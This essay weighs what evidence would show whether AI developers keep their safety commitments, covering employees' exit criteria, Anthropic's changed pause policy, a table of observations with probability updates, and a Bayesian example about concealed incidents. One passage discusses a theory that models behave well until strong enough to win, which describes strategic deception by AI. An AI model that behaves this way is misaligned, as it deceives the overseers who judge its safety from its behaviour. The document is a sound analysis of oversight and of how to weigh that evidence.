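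Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, has challenged its staff to write down in advance what evidence would make them leave. He also asks them how likely the company would be to act as it has if its leaders cared more about winning the race than about the risk of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it were being truthful with them. One employee has published a partial list, saying they would leave if they came to think Anthropic was bad for the world overall, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust were abolished without a good replacement, if the company severely or wilfully violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, or if they lost trust in its leaders' integrity.

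The list was soon tested when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and people asked whether that counted as a violation. The employee replied that changing a policy is completely different from violating it, and that the new version was better for safety. In the same reply, the employee gave clearer examples of violations that outsiders could recognise if they came to light, such as knowingly misleading statements in a risk report or retaliation against somebody who reports a breach. A critic answered that most people had probably understood the old commitment as a promise not to change course. Both readings are possible, and a criterion that needs this much interpretation is hard to apply.

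Another researcher who moved to Anthropic announced a date for deciding whether to stay. Someone suggested publishing the criteria too, to keep the researcher's idea of good safety work from drifting towards the employer's, but the researcher shared them only with a few trusted people. The researcher decided later than planned and stayed, but published a frank account of which expectations had been wrong. Announcing a date is better than nothing, but without public criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence or the standard changed.

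In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would settle for a powerful AGI that performs some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He set the bar this low to show how far he thinks present methods fall short. But the standard describes an outcome and doesn't specify what evidence could show beforehand that a project would meet it.

In an essay discussed in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run a start-up that aims to automate work, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theory and parables where readers would expect evidence. They have a commercial interest in the answer, but the complaint is partly fair. If the theory predicts good behaviour from every model until one is strong enough to win, then good behaviour from weaker models can't count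 against it. The theory could still be true, and it does make some predictions about weaker models. Yudkowsky and Soares ought to become less pessimistic if a safety method correctly predicted how a much stronger model would behave in untested situations, and Amodei ought to worry if such predictions repeatedly failed.

### Observations to look for

The table lists events that would be informative if they happened. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely someone who started at 50% should think the claim is after seeing the event. The last column gives an ordinary explanation for the event that would weaken the evidence.

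| Observation | Claim it bears on | From 50% to about | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer halts its main training run for six months, with a rival close behind, because a result crossed a threshold it had already published | The developer is reliable | 80% | It lacked the chips for the run anyway |
| A board overrules its chief executive on safety, and the decision still stands a year later | The developer is reliable | 75% | The directors wanted to weaken the chief executive for other reasons |
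| Embedded evaluators publish an unredacted finding that blocks a profitable release, and keep their access | The developer is reliable | 70% | The fault was cheap to fix |
| A developer loosens a danger threshold once its model has reached it, and carries on | The developer is reliable | 30% | Outside experts had already called the threshold badly drawn |
| A developer withdraws evaluators' access after they find something serious | The developer is reliable | 20% | An evaluator leaked secrets |
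| Leaders knew about a serious incident and concealed it | The developer is reliable | 10% | They were waiting until they had fixed a flaw that attackers could use |
| Researchers correctly predict how a much stronger model behaves in untested situations | Careful building can work | 70% | The new situations resembled the old ones |
| Inspectors with full powers miss a very large training run for a year | Governments can enforce a ban | 20% | The inspectors were new, and later closed the gap |
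| Somebody trains a frontier model on hardware too common to monitor | Governments can enforce a ban | 15% | The model mostly copied a larger one, which inspectors could have caught |
| A government orders its AI project to continue after the project's safety staff ask to stop | A government project would stop when it should | 20% | Independent experts also found the staff's evidence weak |
| Officials use the project's AI against lawful political opponents | A government project would not abuse its power | 5% | One official acted alone, and the courts punished him |

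Some events of 2026 resemble rows in the table but do not fully match them. OpenAI paused work on Astra over a danger named in its own framework, but only briefly and after an accident. Anthropic stopped METR from checking how Anthropic divided its computing power, but it did so before METR had reached any conclusion, and it left METR's other access in place.

The absence of bad news is informative only if outsiders would have heard it. Suppose a developer has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. Suppose also that half of unreliable developers conceal a serious incident in a given year, that reliable ones never do, and that one concealment in five becomes public. A year without a scandal raises the chance that the developer is reliable to only 53 per cent. If evaluators and whistleblowers exposed four concealments in five, it would raise the chance to 62 per cent. Better checks therefore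 make a clean record stronger evidence of reliability, which gives reliable developers a selfish reason to ask for them.

People on both sides should fill in their own percentages before any of these events happens. Afterwards, the developer's defenders will find the innocent explanation more persuasive than its critics will, and neither group will be able to say how much of that judgement came from the event and how much from the view they already held.
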